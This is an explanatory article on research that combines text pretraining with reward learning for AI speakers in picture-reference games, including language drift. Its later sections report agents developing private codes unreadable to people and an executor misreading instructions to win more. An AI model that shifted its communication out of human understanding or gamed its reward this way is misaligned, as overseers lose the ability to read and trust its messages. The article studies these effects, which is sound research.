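# Angeliki Lazaridou on Combining Functional and Structural Language Learning

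## Why combine learning from text with learning from use?

A machine can learn a human language in two ways. It can study text, in which case a neural network works through a large body of human writing and adjusts itself until it predicts the next word well. Or it can practise, in which case the network produces words and receives a reward when they lead to the right result. Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman, who all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) that neither way is enough by itself. They thought a machine should learn how to phrase things from text and what to say from reward. They called learning from text structural learning, because a network that predicts words picks up the patterns of a language, and learning from reward functional learning, because only success at a task counts.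 The three contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Lazaridou started out working on learning from text. Her doctorate at the University of Trento, under Marco Baroni, concerned grounded language learning, in which a network connects words to something outside the text, such as images. According to the account accompanying her 2022 keynote, *On opportunities and challenges on communicating using Large Language Models*, she was walking to the lab one day in late 2015 when she realized that interaction and communication should play a key role in this kind of learning. Most of her work over the next few years followed from this idea. In a talk at Edinburgh in May 2019, *Multi-agent language games for language learning*, she argued that models that learn from text capture the structure of language very well, but not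 the fact that people have intentions and use words to get things done with others. By the time she gave the keynote in September 2022 at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue systems, she was a staff research scientist at DeepMind and spent most of her time on large language models, particularly on keeping them up to date as the world changes.

### Prediction and reward

In pretraining on text, the network is given the beginning of a sentence and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the word the human writer used. Formally, training minimizes −Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), where wᵢ is the i-th word of the human text.

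In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own message instead of copying a human sentence. It then receives a reward r and adjusts itself to make that message more likely if r is positive and less likely if r is negative. The simplest rule of this kind, REINFORCE, minimizes −r Σ log p(mᵢ | m₁ … mᵢ₋₁), where mᵢ is the i-th word of the message. This is nearly the same as the formula for copying human sentences, except that the network learns to repeat its own words when they earn a positive reward, rather than a person's words.

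A reward requires a task, and in this line of research the task is usually a referential game, a descendant of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees a target image and one or more other images, called distractors, and sends a message. A listener sees the same images without knowing which is the target, reads the message and picks an image. In the 2020 version, both players receive +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The rules don't require the message to be in English or to resemble any language.

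### What text leaves out

Lazaridou and her co-authors argue that text alone is not enough because people use words to coordinate with each other and make things happen, an old idea in the philosophy of language that they take from Wittgenstein, J. L. Austin and Herbert Clark. A network that predicts text can learn that adjectives come before nouns, and a good deal about which words are related in meaning. But it never uses language to get something done with someone else, so it gets no feedback on whether a sentence achieved its purpose.

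Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) argue in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that an agent cannot learn to interact through passive exposure to data, even when the data are records of interactions. This holds more or less by definition, since a network that only reads has not practised interacting. But a great deal of text consists of people talking to each other, and a network that has only read it may still perform well when someone talks to it. The paper's supporting evidence was that chatbots were still extremely limited, which soon became outdated. Two years later, in the abstract of her keynote, Lazaridou credited large language models with human-like text and simple conversations of a few turns, though she said they still had trouble with dialogue that is goal-driven, safe and factual. The argument is therefore better read as a claim that learning from text leaves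 a gap, whose size has to be measured for each task.

### Codes that work and are not language

An alternative is to drop the text and let machines learn language entirely by using it. Researchers call the result emergent communication, a code that agents invent from scratch because a shared reward depends on it. Lazaridou began with this approach. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni had two untrained networks play a referential game with pairs of images and a fixed stock of meaningless symbols. The networks learned to play well, and they nearly solved the game even with only two symbols, which should be too few for anyone who uses words to name things. The speaker had found a code that was efficient but useless outside the game. It compared raw numbers in the two images' encodings, and sent one symbol if some value was higher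 in the target image and the other if it was lower.

A larger experiment had similarly mixed results. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of object, and their networks picked the right image almost every time. One speaker design reached 99% success with two symbols. Another used up to 58, and these matched human categories such as *mammal* or *weapon* better than chance would predict. But Lazaridou and Baroni recount a replication in which networks trained on photographs did nearly as well when they played with blobs of random visual noise, so the symbols were not words for animals and weapons.

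The 2020 paper relies mainly on two studies by other groups. Human languages are compositional, so anyone who knows the words *blue* and *square* can describe a blue square the first time they see one. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents would develop a compositional language, using 64 objects that each had one of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes by asking. With 64 symbols each, the agents solved every training case, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used what amounted to a private codebook, with its own pairs of symbols for each object. Because the codebook had no entries for new objects, success on unseen objects was 25.6%. Cutting the vocabularies to three question symbols (one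 per attribute) and twelve answer symbols (one per value) raised this only to 38.5%. The code became compositional, and success on unseen objects reached 74.4%, when Kottur and colleagues both cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds.

The other study, *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), concerns word length. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni and colleagues gave a speaker network a thousand inputs, some far more frequent than others, and let it send messages of up to 30 symbols. Nearly all the messages that emerged were long, and the most frequent inputs got the longest ones. The researchers traced this to an imbalance between the two networks: long messages are easier for the listener to tell apart and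 take the speaker no extra effort to produce. When they added a penalty for long messages, the human pattern appeared.

That last result shows that reward alone yields codes unlike human language, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to find the missing pressure and add it. Restricting memory and vocabulary did something similar for compositionality, and *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of the field, reports that later simulations have recovered Zipf's law by building in human-like biases towards efficiency. But even if added pressures gave the code every property of a human language, it would still not be a language that any human speaks. An English speaker who doesn't know which sound stands for *dog* can't use the code, even if it is perfectly compositional and its common words are short.

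### The "what" and the "how"

Training on text teaches a machine English but gives it no purpose for using it, while reward gives it a purpose but doesn't teach it English, so the 2020 proposal combines the two. A model trained on general human language provides the wording of an utterance (the "how"), and reward determines what is worth saying in the situation (the "what"). Lazaridou and her co-authors point out that this division is an old one. Engineers who built text-generating programs in the 1990s separated content planning from surface realization, a scheme that Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale described in 1997. A program that writes weather reports, for example, first selects the readings that matter and then puts them into sentences. Neural networks had largely merged the two steps, and the proposal separates them again.

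I should not be read as a clean cut, though.

A network that learns from captions also learns which things people bother to mention about a picture, which is content rather than structure. A footnote in the paper defines structural learning loosely as learning whatever word statistics supply. The name was chosen because structure is a large part of those statistics.

Lazaridou wanted to combine the two from the start. The May 2016 paper warned that agents could "drift" into a language of their own, and it proposed adding text prediction to the game, on the model of AlphaGo, which learned Go both from human games and from playing itself. Lazaridou and colleagues made a first attempt in the experiment with 463 kinds of object, where the speaker spent half its time playing the game and half practising naming objects with 100 ordinary English labels. They then showed people the speaker's word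 with two new images and asked which image the word fitted better. People chose correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Few of the images showed anything the speaker had a label for, so it had to improvise. It used *dolphin* for a stretch of sea, for example, and all ten people who saw that pair chose the right image.

### Is there anything to gain?

Combining the two kinds of learning is worthwhile only if a speaker with perfect English but no grasp of the game does noticeably worse than one who has both the English and the grasp of the game. In 2020, Lazaridou and her colleagues checked this with people before they trained any models. They used Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon-like pictures in which two children, Mike and Jenny, camp, play and run into bears. Each picture comes with about six captions written by people, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear".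 The captions cover different characters and actions, so a speaker has something to choose between. Photographs are more realistic, but their captions tend to repeat one salient fact. The researchers used the test pictures to make 1,000 easy pairs of target and distractor and 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the two pictures are more alike.

A human speaker then played with a human listener and could only send one of the target's existing captions. In one condition, the speaker could not see the distractor and had to pick a caption at random. In the other, the speaker saw both pictures and could pick a caption that told them apart.

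| Human speaker | Easy pairs | Difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random caption, distractor hidden | 92% | 81% |
| Chosen caption, distractor visible | 100% | 97% |

Every caption in both conditions is good English and true of the target, so the 16-point gap on difficult pairs comes entirely from which caption is chosen. This is a very direct demonstration of the "what", but a small one, with only 50 rounds per condition. If the rounds are treated as independent games, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 28 points. Learning from text also accounts for most of the success in this game. A listener who guesses is right half the time, so random but truthful captions already cover about two-thirds of the distance from guessing to 97%, and reward adds the rest.

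### Which should come first?

The proposal also has agents learn human language first and learn from reward afterwards. Much of the field had planned to do the opposite, letting agents invent a language and then translating it into a human one. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared the two orders directly in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. Supervision here means imitating examples of the target language, and self-play means two agents playing the game together for reward.

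They used two games. In the first, a speaker describes an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and the listener has to reconstruct it. The target language is artificial, with a separate word for every value, and the measure is how many examples the agents need to reach 95% accuracy. The second is a referential game with photographs, nine distractors and English captions, and the measure is accuracy after 10,000 examples. In both games, the agents did best when they went through all the examples before any self-play.

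Lowe and colleagues give three reasons to combine learning from text with learning from use. First, inventing a language is hard, since neither a speaker that babbles nor a listener that ignores it gains by changing alone. Second, the languages that do emerge are unlike human ones, so there is little to carry over. Third, repairing emergent languages one pressure at a time may not be enough, even if it gives them the right structure. Lowe and colleagues tested this by writing a family of languages by hand with exactly the structure of the target and training an agent on those first. The agent still needed three times as many examples as one from the group that had started with the target language.

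A toy case with ten words and ten meanings shows why. Agents that start with self-play settle on some complete code. When they later see examples of a few words in the target language, they correct those words and leave the rest unchanged, so two words end up with the same meaning. Agents that start with the examples have those words right, and self-play then matches the other words to the remaining meanings.

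This is good support for putting human language first, with some reservations. Lowe and colleagues measured how well a listener understands, while the 2020 DeepMind paper is about training a speaker. Lowe and colleagues also did not try pretraining on large text collections separate from the task. The two papers are not entirely independent either. Lowe and colleagues thank Lazaridou in their acknowledgements and write that conversations with her and her simultaneous work considerably changed the direction of their own.

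In their photograph game, agents that had supervision first and then only self-play did much worse than agents that kept returning to the human examples. Most rounds of self-play lowered the agents' performance in English, and the next round of supervision brought it back up. Learning English first did not stop later training on reward from making it worse.

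## How can a reward guide what a speaker says without damaging its English?

Training on reward can damage a speaker's English because it changes the same weights (the numbers inside the network) that store the English. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compared speakers that differ in which weights the reward can change. At one extreme, the reward shapes everything the speaker produces. At the other, the weights that store its English stay frozen, and the reward trains only a small added component that chooses among finished sentences.

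### Where the reward comes from

Ideally, the reward would come from a person playing the game, but the researchers trained the speakers with a machine listener and used people only to test them. The listener turns each picture and the message into a list of numbers, then picks the picture whose list matches the message's more closely. The speaker receives the usual reward of +1 or −1 depending on that choice. Because the researchers know which picture is the target, they can train the listener on the right answer instead of the reward.

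They used two kinds of listener. The joint listener learns together with the speaker. It starts with no English and learns to interpret whatever the speaker sends. If the speaker always sends *tent* for pictures of a bear, the joint listener will learn to pick the bear, and the speaker will still be rewarded.

The fixed listener learned from human captions beforehand and then stayed unchanged. For each pair of pictures, it learned to find the target from whichever of the target's captions shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. A speaker playing with this listener had to use words roughly as people did in the captions. Lazaridou and colleagues first trained their speakers with joint listeners and later retrained four of them with the fixed one.

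### Speakers whose wording the reward can change

The speaker that learns from reward alone starts without any language. It sees both pictures and writes ten-symbol messages using a set of 100 symbols. The reward changes all the weights that produce the message.

The reward changes none of the captioning speaker's weights. This speaker learned to describe single pictures from human captions, with a vocabulary of 2,685 words, and its input never includes the distractor. One version is greedy, taking the most probable word at each step. Another generates 20 captions at random and sends the most probable one.

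Reward fine-tuning starts with this captioning model and continues its training in the game, so the reward changes the captioning weights. The fine-tuned speaker still sees only the target, because the captioning model takes only one picture as input and adding a second is not simple. It can learn about distractors only indirectly, from which captions tend to earn a reward. For example, it might learn that hats are usually worth mentioning, but it can't know that both children are wearing hats in this round.

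In multi-task training, the speaker practises captioning and plays the game at the same time. Training minimizes λf × (game loss) + λs × (captioning loss), with λf set to 1 and λs to either 0.1 or 1. Both losses act on the same weights, so the human captions pull the speaker towards English while the reward pulls it towards whatever wins the game. Havrylov and Titov (2017) had tried a similar mixture on photographs in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Adding the game made the captions roughly one word longer and left them about as close to human ones as before. No people played the game, so the experiment couldn't show whether the captions had become more useful.

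### What a KL penalty aims for

Lazaridou and colleagues also fine-tuned a speaker with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original captioning model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name, is

KL(new‖original) = Σ new(m) × log(new(m) / original(m)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages m, and new(m) and original(m) are the probabilities that the two models give to m. It is zero if the models agree completely and positive otherwise. With a penalty of weight β, training tries to maximize

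Σ new(m) × reward(m) − β × KL(new‖original).

It is possible to work out exactly which model does this best, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Define a third model, best(m) = original(m) × exp(reward(m)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives reward(m) = β log(best(m)/original(m)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with original(m) cancel, which leaves

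β log Z − β × KL(new‖best).

The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the new model equals the best one. The best model is therefore proportional to original(m) × exp(reward(m)/β).

With the penalty, the optimum multiplies the original model's probability for each message by a factor that increases with the message's reward. Two messages with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other, and a garbled message that the captioning model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is much higher. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the messages with the highest reward, whether or not they are English.

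The 2020 experiments used a β of 0.1. Suppose that one caption wins 90% of its games, for an average reward of 0.8, and another wins 80%, for an average of 0.6. By the formula, fine-tuning should multiply the odds of the first caption against the second by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. (This ignores a further term that the researchers added to encourage varied messages.)

The formula describes where training should end up, but real training can end up elsewhere. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a model with two groups of equally correct responses in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*. Training drew batches of only 8 to 32 responses, so one group would become more common by chance, and further training widened the gap. In 92% of 900 runs, a group became so rare that the average batch contained less than one example of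 it, and only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 steps.

The penalty's effect also depends on which model it uses. Havrylov and Titov, whom the 2020 paper cites for its penalty, used a model of English text that did not take the pictures as input. They warned that such a penalty preserves the statistics of English but not the meanings of words, so *red* might come to mean blue. A captioning model is a better choice because it gives *red* a low probability when nothing in the picture is red. The same kind of penalty, already used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), later became common in training large language models on human preferences.

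### Choosing among finished sentences

The new method in the 2020 paper is the reranker. The captioning model learns from human captions as before, then the researchers freeze it. In each round it generates 20 captions of the target at random, and a separate component, which sees both pictures, chooses one. The reward changes only this component's weights, so it can affect which caption the speaker sends but not how the captions are worded.

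Lazaridou and colleagues tried two rerankers. In the formulas below, s is a candidate sentence, t indicates which picture is the target, u is both pictures, and u_t is the target picture alone.

The first is a product of experts, which multiplies the opinions of two models:

score(s) ∝ p(s|u,t)^λf × p(s|u_t)^λs.

The factor p(s|u_t) is the frozen captioning model's probability for the sentence, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 20 candidates add up to 1. The factor p(s|u,t) is the part that learns from reward. It combines the two pictures into one list of numbers, scores how well each candidate matches that list, and converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers set λf to 1 and tried λs at 0 and 1.

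The second is a noisy channel reranker, which splits the score differently:

score(s) ∝ p(t|s,u) × p(s|u_t).

Here the learned factor compares the candidate with each picture separately and estimates how likely a listener who reads the candidate is to pick the target. The speaker thus has its own model of the listener, which it improves through reward without access to the real listener's internal workings. In principle, the real listener could be a person who only reports whether the guess was right.

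Both rerankers treat a candidate as an unordered collection of words, so the learned factor cannot distinguish "Mike is chasing Jenny" from "Jenny is chasing Mike". They can work this way because the captioning model has already put the words in order.

An invented example shows how the noisy channel works. In the target, Mike is holding a ball and wearing a pirate hat. In the distractor, he has the same ball but no hat. The example uses only three candidates for brevity.

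| Candidate | Captioning model | Listener model | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike is holding a ball | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 35% |
| Mike is wearing a hat | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 51% |
| The pirate hat is on Mike | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 13% |

The captioning model alone would pick the first sentence, which is the most natural caption but fits both pictures, while the listener model alone would pick the third, which is slightly clearer but oddly worded. When the two models' scores are multiplied, the second sentence scores highest, with about 51% of the total.

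Much of this design already appeared in Andreas and Klein's (2016) *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, which used the same collection of cartoon pictures, sampled captions from a captioning model and scored them with a listener model. That listener model learned from human captions and took no part in any game. The 2020 rerankers add learning from reward, which lets them adapt to a listener whose workings are unknown.

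Reranking is closely related to best-of-n sampling. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in this method a language model generates n responses and a reward model picks the best one, without any retraining. Reranking is also related to the KL penalty. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers a version that picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β), and proves that the result approaches the optimum under a KL penalty as n grows. Fine-tuning and reranking can therefore have the same aim, but fine-tuning changes the captioning model's weights, while reranking leaves them unchanged and discards most of the captions the model generates.

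### How well people understood the speakers

Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the listener on the difficult pairs and collected 400 answers for each speaker. The table compares people's success with that of each speaker's joint listener.

| Speaker | What the reward changes | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | All message-producing weights | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captioning only (greedy) | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.78 |
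| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | Captioning weights | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | Captioning weights | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task, λs = 0.1 | Captioning weights | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, λs = 1 | Captioning weights | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | Reranker only | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λs = 1 | Reranker only | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | Reranker only | 0.83 | 0.86 |

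The reward-only speaker communicated almost perfectly with its joint listener, but people did no better than chance with its messages. More surprisingly, all four speakers that combined the two kinds of learning by letting the reward change the captioning weights did worse with people than the plain captioning model, though they did better with their joint listeners. The KL penalty recovered 7 of the 16 points lost to fine-tuning, and giving captioning more weight in multi-task training did not help.

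With 400 answers per speaker, chance would not normally produce falls of 7 to 16 points. But the researchers collected answers for the captioning model and the rerankers in one session and for the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers in another, so some of the difference could come from the sessions.

Of the rerankers, only the noisy channel was significantly better than greedy captioning. Its 0.86 nearly matches the 0.87 that people reached when the simple word-overlap rule picked from the target's human-written captions. The product of experts did no better with λs = 1 than with λs = 0, perhaps because the captioning model's preferences then count twice, first in choosing the candidates and again in scoring them. Andreas and Klein likewise found that a weight of 0.02 on the captioning model, against 0.98 on the listener model, was enough for almost perfectly fluent captions.

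Better captions would probably help the rerankers further. When the rerankers chose among human-written captions of the target, people's success rose to 0.93 with the product of experts and 0.88 with the noisy channel.

The comparison between rerankers and fine-tuned speakers is not quite fair, because only the rerankers see the distractor. Part of their lead may come from this extra information. The comparison with the captioning model is better evidence that the reward damaged the fine-tuned speakers' English, because that model doesn't see the distractor either and still beat them by 9 and 16 points.

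A reward does not always damage a speaker's English. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used a reward to change a captioning model's weights. On one collection of web images, the new captions helped people more than the original model's captions or the human-written ones did.

### Retraining with the fixed listener

In the first round of experiments, the researchers used the fixed listener only as a second test, and its success with a speaker was a good guide to how well people would do with the same speaker. They then retrained four of the speakers, using the fixed listener as the source of reward.

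| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after fixed training | Fixed listener, after fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Multi-task, λs = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the fixed listener helps the weaker speakers. It did help fine-tuning and the product of experts, but people's success with the multi-task speaker fell by 3 points, which may be chance. The noisy channel's lead over the product of experts shrank to one point, so there is little reason to prefer either reranker. Both speakers with altered captioning weights still scored below plain captioning's 0.78.

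The multi-task speaker also shows that testing a speaker with the same listener used to train it can be misleading. After joint training, it scored 0.71 with both the fixed listener and people. Further training with the fixed listener raised its score with that listener to 0.80 but did not improve its score with people. The speaker had apparently learned messages that suited this particular network, even though the network had been trained on human captions and could no longer change. The noisy channel showed almost no gap between its scores with the listener and with people.

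### When none of the captions will do

A reranker can only choose from the captions the captioning model generates. If the hat is the only difference between the pictures and none of the 20 captions mentions it, even the best caption won't distinguish them. Training the reranker longer can't fix this, because the reward doesn't influence which captions the model generates.

Lazaridou and colleagues point out this limit themselves. They expected reranking to work poorly with a more general language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because its sentences might have little to do with the situation. A captioning model at least describes the right picture. The chance that none of 20 independent samples suits the task is about 12% if one sentence in ten is suitable, and about 82% if only one in a hundred is.

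Generating more candidates helps up to a point. In Andreas and Klein's version of the game, people picked the right picture 66% of the time when the speaker generated one candidate, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation for a gain of two points.

More candidates can even do harm if the reranker that scores them is imperfect. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that the results of choosing among samples depend on how well the original model covers the good responses, and that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n is too large. A bigger pool contains more good sentences, but also more bad ones that the reranker wrongly scores highly. Freezing the captioning model protects a speaker's grammar, but it does not guarantee that people will understand the sentence the reranker scores highest.

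## How does language drift, and how can it be detected?

A speaker drifts away from English because it earns the same +1 reward for any wording that leads the listener to pick the target picture. The speaker first learns good English from captions, but once it trains on the game alone, it gets no extra reward for keeping that English.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyze semantic drift in a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. The two win if the executor pushes red for a triangle and blue for a square. They can win every time if the messages keep their English meanings, but also if the meanings are swapped, so that "push red" makes the executor push blue.

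Let I be the probability that the instructor sends the correct English message, and E the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. They win with probability IE + (1 − I)(1 − E). Training therefore raises I when E is above one half and lowers it when E is below, and I affects E in the same way. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with swapped meanings whenever I + E starts below 1. For example, an executor that starts at E = 0.7 will stop following the English meanings if its instructor starts at I = 0.2.

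The training objective also does not favor English in larger networks. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show that the training loss in games of this kind splits into two parts. One part shrinks as the messages become less ambiguous, and the other as the listener gets closer to the best possible reading of them. Neither part refers to any human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, similarly prove that when language models are rewarded only for their final answers, the reward does not limit how far the text before the answer can move from human language.

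### Two translators who stopped using English

Researchers had noticed drift before 2020. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate in English. The programs' language diverged from human language if both negotiators kept learning, so the researchers held one fixed. They gave no figures for the divergence. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which they could measure drift.

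Their game has two translation networks. The first turns a French sentence into English, and the second turns that English into German. The researchers first trained both on human translations of talks, then trained them together on picture captions that exist in all three languages. In this joint training, the first network's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, while the second learned from the correct German directly. The researchers kept the human English captions out of joint training and used them only to score the first network's English with BLEU, which measures how closely a text overlaps with a human reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

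Practice raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the German improvement did not require the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the French–English network and trained only its partner, the German score still reached 22.37. Letting both networks learn raised the German score by about two more points and lowered the English score by almost fifteen.

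One message described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table as "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated five more times. The partner still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at a table. One pair of networks used "punk" to mean a child in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data links the two words, so the networks must have developed this usage during practice.

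Lee and colleagues tried two constraints. The first added a reward for messages that were probable under a language model trained on English text. This brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the model's training text. The messages read better but could still lose content. In one example, the message no longer said that the old man's jacket was black. The second constraint rewarded messages that a separate network could match to the right picture. Using both constraints raised the English score to between 23.65 and 26.24, close to where it started. With the picture constraint alone, the score reached only 14.20, since a jumble of the right words can still match a picture.

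German improved as well, to about 28 with both constraints. In this game, then, the networks drifted because nothing kept them to English, and they did better at the task with constraints that kept them to it.

### Three kinds of drift

Lee and colleagues separated drift in syntax from drift in meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues adopted this division in 2020 and added a third kind.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. For example, the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty described one picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.

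Semantic drift occurs when words stop matching what they literally describe. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, and it used *tree* for the ground at other times too. This speaker was a product-of-experts reranker, so the reward had not changed its captioning weights. A frozen captioning model still generates some false captions, and a reranker can learn to prefer them if its listener has learned to interpret them correctly.

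Pragmatic drift occurs when the speaker's partner and a person interpret the same message differently. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. The sentence was good English and true of the target, but a person could only guess which picture was the target, while the joint listener picked the right one.

The boundaries between kinds of drift are not always this clear, and other researchers define the third kind differently. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call their third kind functional drift and give the example of a program that agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

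### Scoring the messages

Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift as log p(m), the log probability of message m according to a language model trained on human text. They measured semantic drift as log p(m|i), the log probability of the message according to a captioning model that also takes the target image i as input. In both cases a lower number means more drift. They also counted how many of a message's words and three-word sequences appear in human captions of the target.

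| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m\|i) | Words shared | Three-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only (greedy) | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Multi-task, λs = 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Multi-task, λs = 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
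| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Product of experts, λs = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The scores detect serious damage well. After fine-tuning, log p(m) is −442 without the KL penalty and −11.75 with it. The reward changed the captioning weights of four speakers. Each of them scored lower than all four speakers whose weights it didn't change, and people also understood them less well.

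Within those two groups, fluency is a poor guide to how well people understand a speaker. The noisy channel speaker is less fluent than greedy captioning by this measure, yet people understood it better. People also understood one multi-task speaker slightly better than the other, although its fluency score was much worse. The language model scores a caption without access to the distractor, so "Mike has a hat" gets the same score whether or not it helps the listener tell the target from the distractor.

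The two probability scores also do not separate structural from semantic drift very well. They rank the eight speakers in the same order, presumably because a garbled sentence is improbable with or without the picture. Counting shared words has the opposite weakness, since it ignores word order. The multi-task speaker that produced "mike is jenny on the the tent" shares more words with the human captions than the noisy channel speaker does.

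Lazaridou and colleagues also checked, for each speaker separately, whether each score could distinguish the messages people understood from the ones they didn't. The share of words in common with human captions did so for six of the eight speakers in the table, log p(m) for three and log p(m|i) for none. No score worked for the noisy channel speaker, which people understood best. The most useful score requires human captions of the picture the speaker is describing, which a speaker in a new situation would not have.

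To measure pragmatic drift, the researchers subtracted people's success from the joint listener's success. The gap was largest for the reward-only speaker, but its messages weren't English at all, so the gap alone can't show which kind of drift is responsible. A gap can also appear when nobody misunderstands the messages. In *Deal or No Deal?*, training on reward raised a negotiator's average score against a machine from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues attribute this largely to aggressive bargaining, which led people to walk away from offers they understood.

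### A private code made of true sentences

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues ruled out the other two kinds by having the product-of-experts reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target, up to five per picture. Every message was therefore fluent and true. They then varied how much of the system could learn during the game. In the main experiments, they had kept the image networks, which turn each picture into a list of numbers, frozen at this stage, partly to prevent further drift. Here they unfroze the speaker's image network, and then the listener's as well.

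| What learns during the game, besides the joint listener's usual weights | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

As more parts of the system learned, the machines communicated better with each other, but people found the speaker harder to understand, even though it was still choosing from the same human sentences.

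True sentences can form a private code because the choice of sentence carries information of its own. Suppose the two networks come to use captions that mention Jenny when the target is the darker picture, and all other captions when it is the lighter one. If about half of all captions mention her, the speaker will find the kind it needs among five true captions about 31 times out of 32. The listener can then compare the brightness of the two pictures and ignore what the caption says about Jenny. A person who reads the caption for its content can tell which picture is the target only when the caption happens to be false of the other one.

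Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the networks might have come to use "Mike has a hat" for a yellow hat, or for the picture with the lower pixel intensity. They compare this to the "conceptual pacts" that people form in conversation, when two partners settle on their own way of referring to something. These are guesses, but an earlier experiment makes them plausible. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) ran the replication in which networks trained on photographs could also play the game with random noise, and they looked at how the networks represented the photographs. The speaker's and listener's representations matched almost perfectly in which pictures they treated as similar, with a correlation of 0.98, but their correlation with the original image encodings was only 0.33. Two similar pictures of avocados had moved far apart, and pictures of a cabin in a field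 and a telephone had moved close together.

Jacob and colleagues found a close parallel in a strategy game. Their instructor could send only one of 500 common instructions written by people, and the executor carried it out. After the two had trained together to win, the executor sometimes built a spearman when the instruction called for a swordman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so misreading the instruction gave the pair an advantage.

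### How strong is the evidence?

The gap in the caption experiment widens by 12 points, and two-thirds of that comes from the joint listener's improvement. This improvement need not involve a private code, because a listener that can adjust its image network may simply get better at recognizing hats. The four-point fall in human success is harder to explain without a private code, but it could just about be chance. If each figure is based on 400 answers, as in the main study, the difference has a standard error of about two points.

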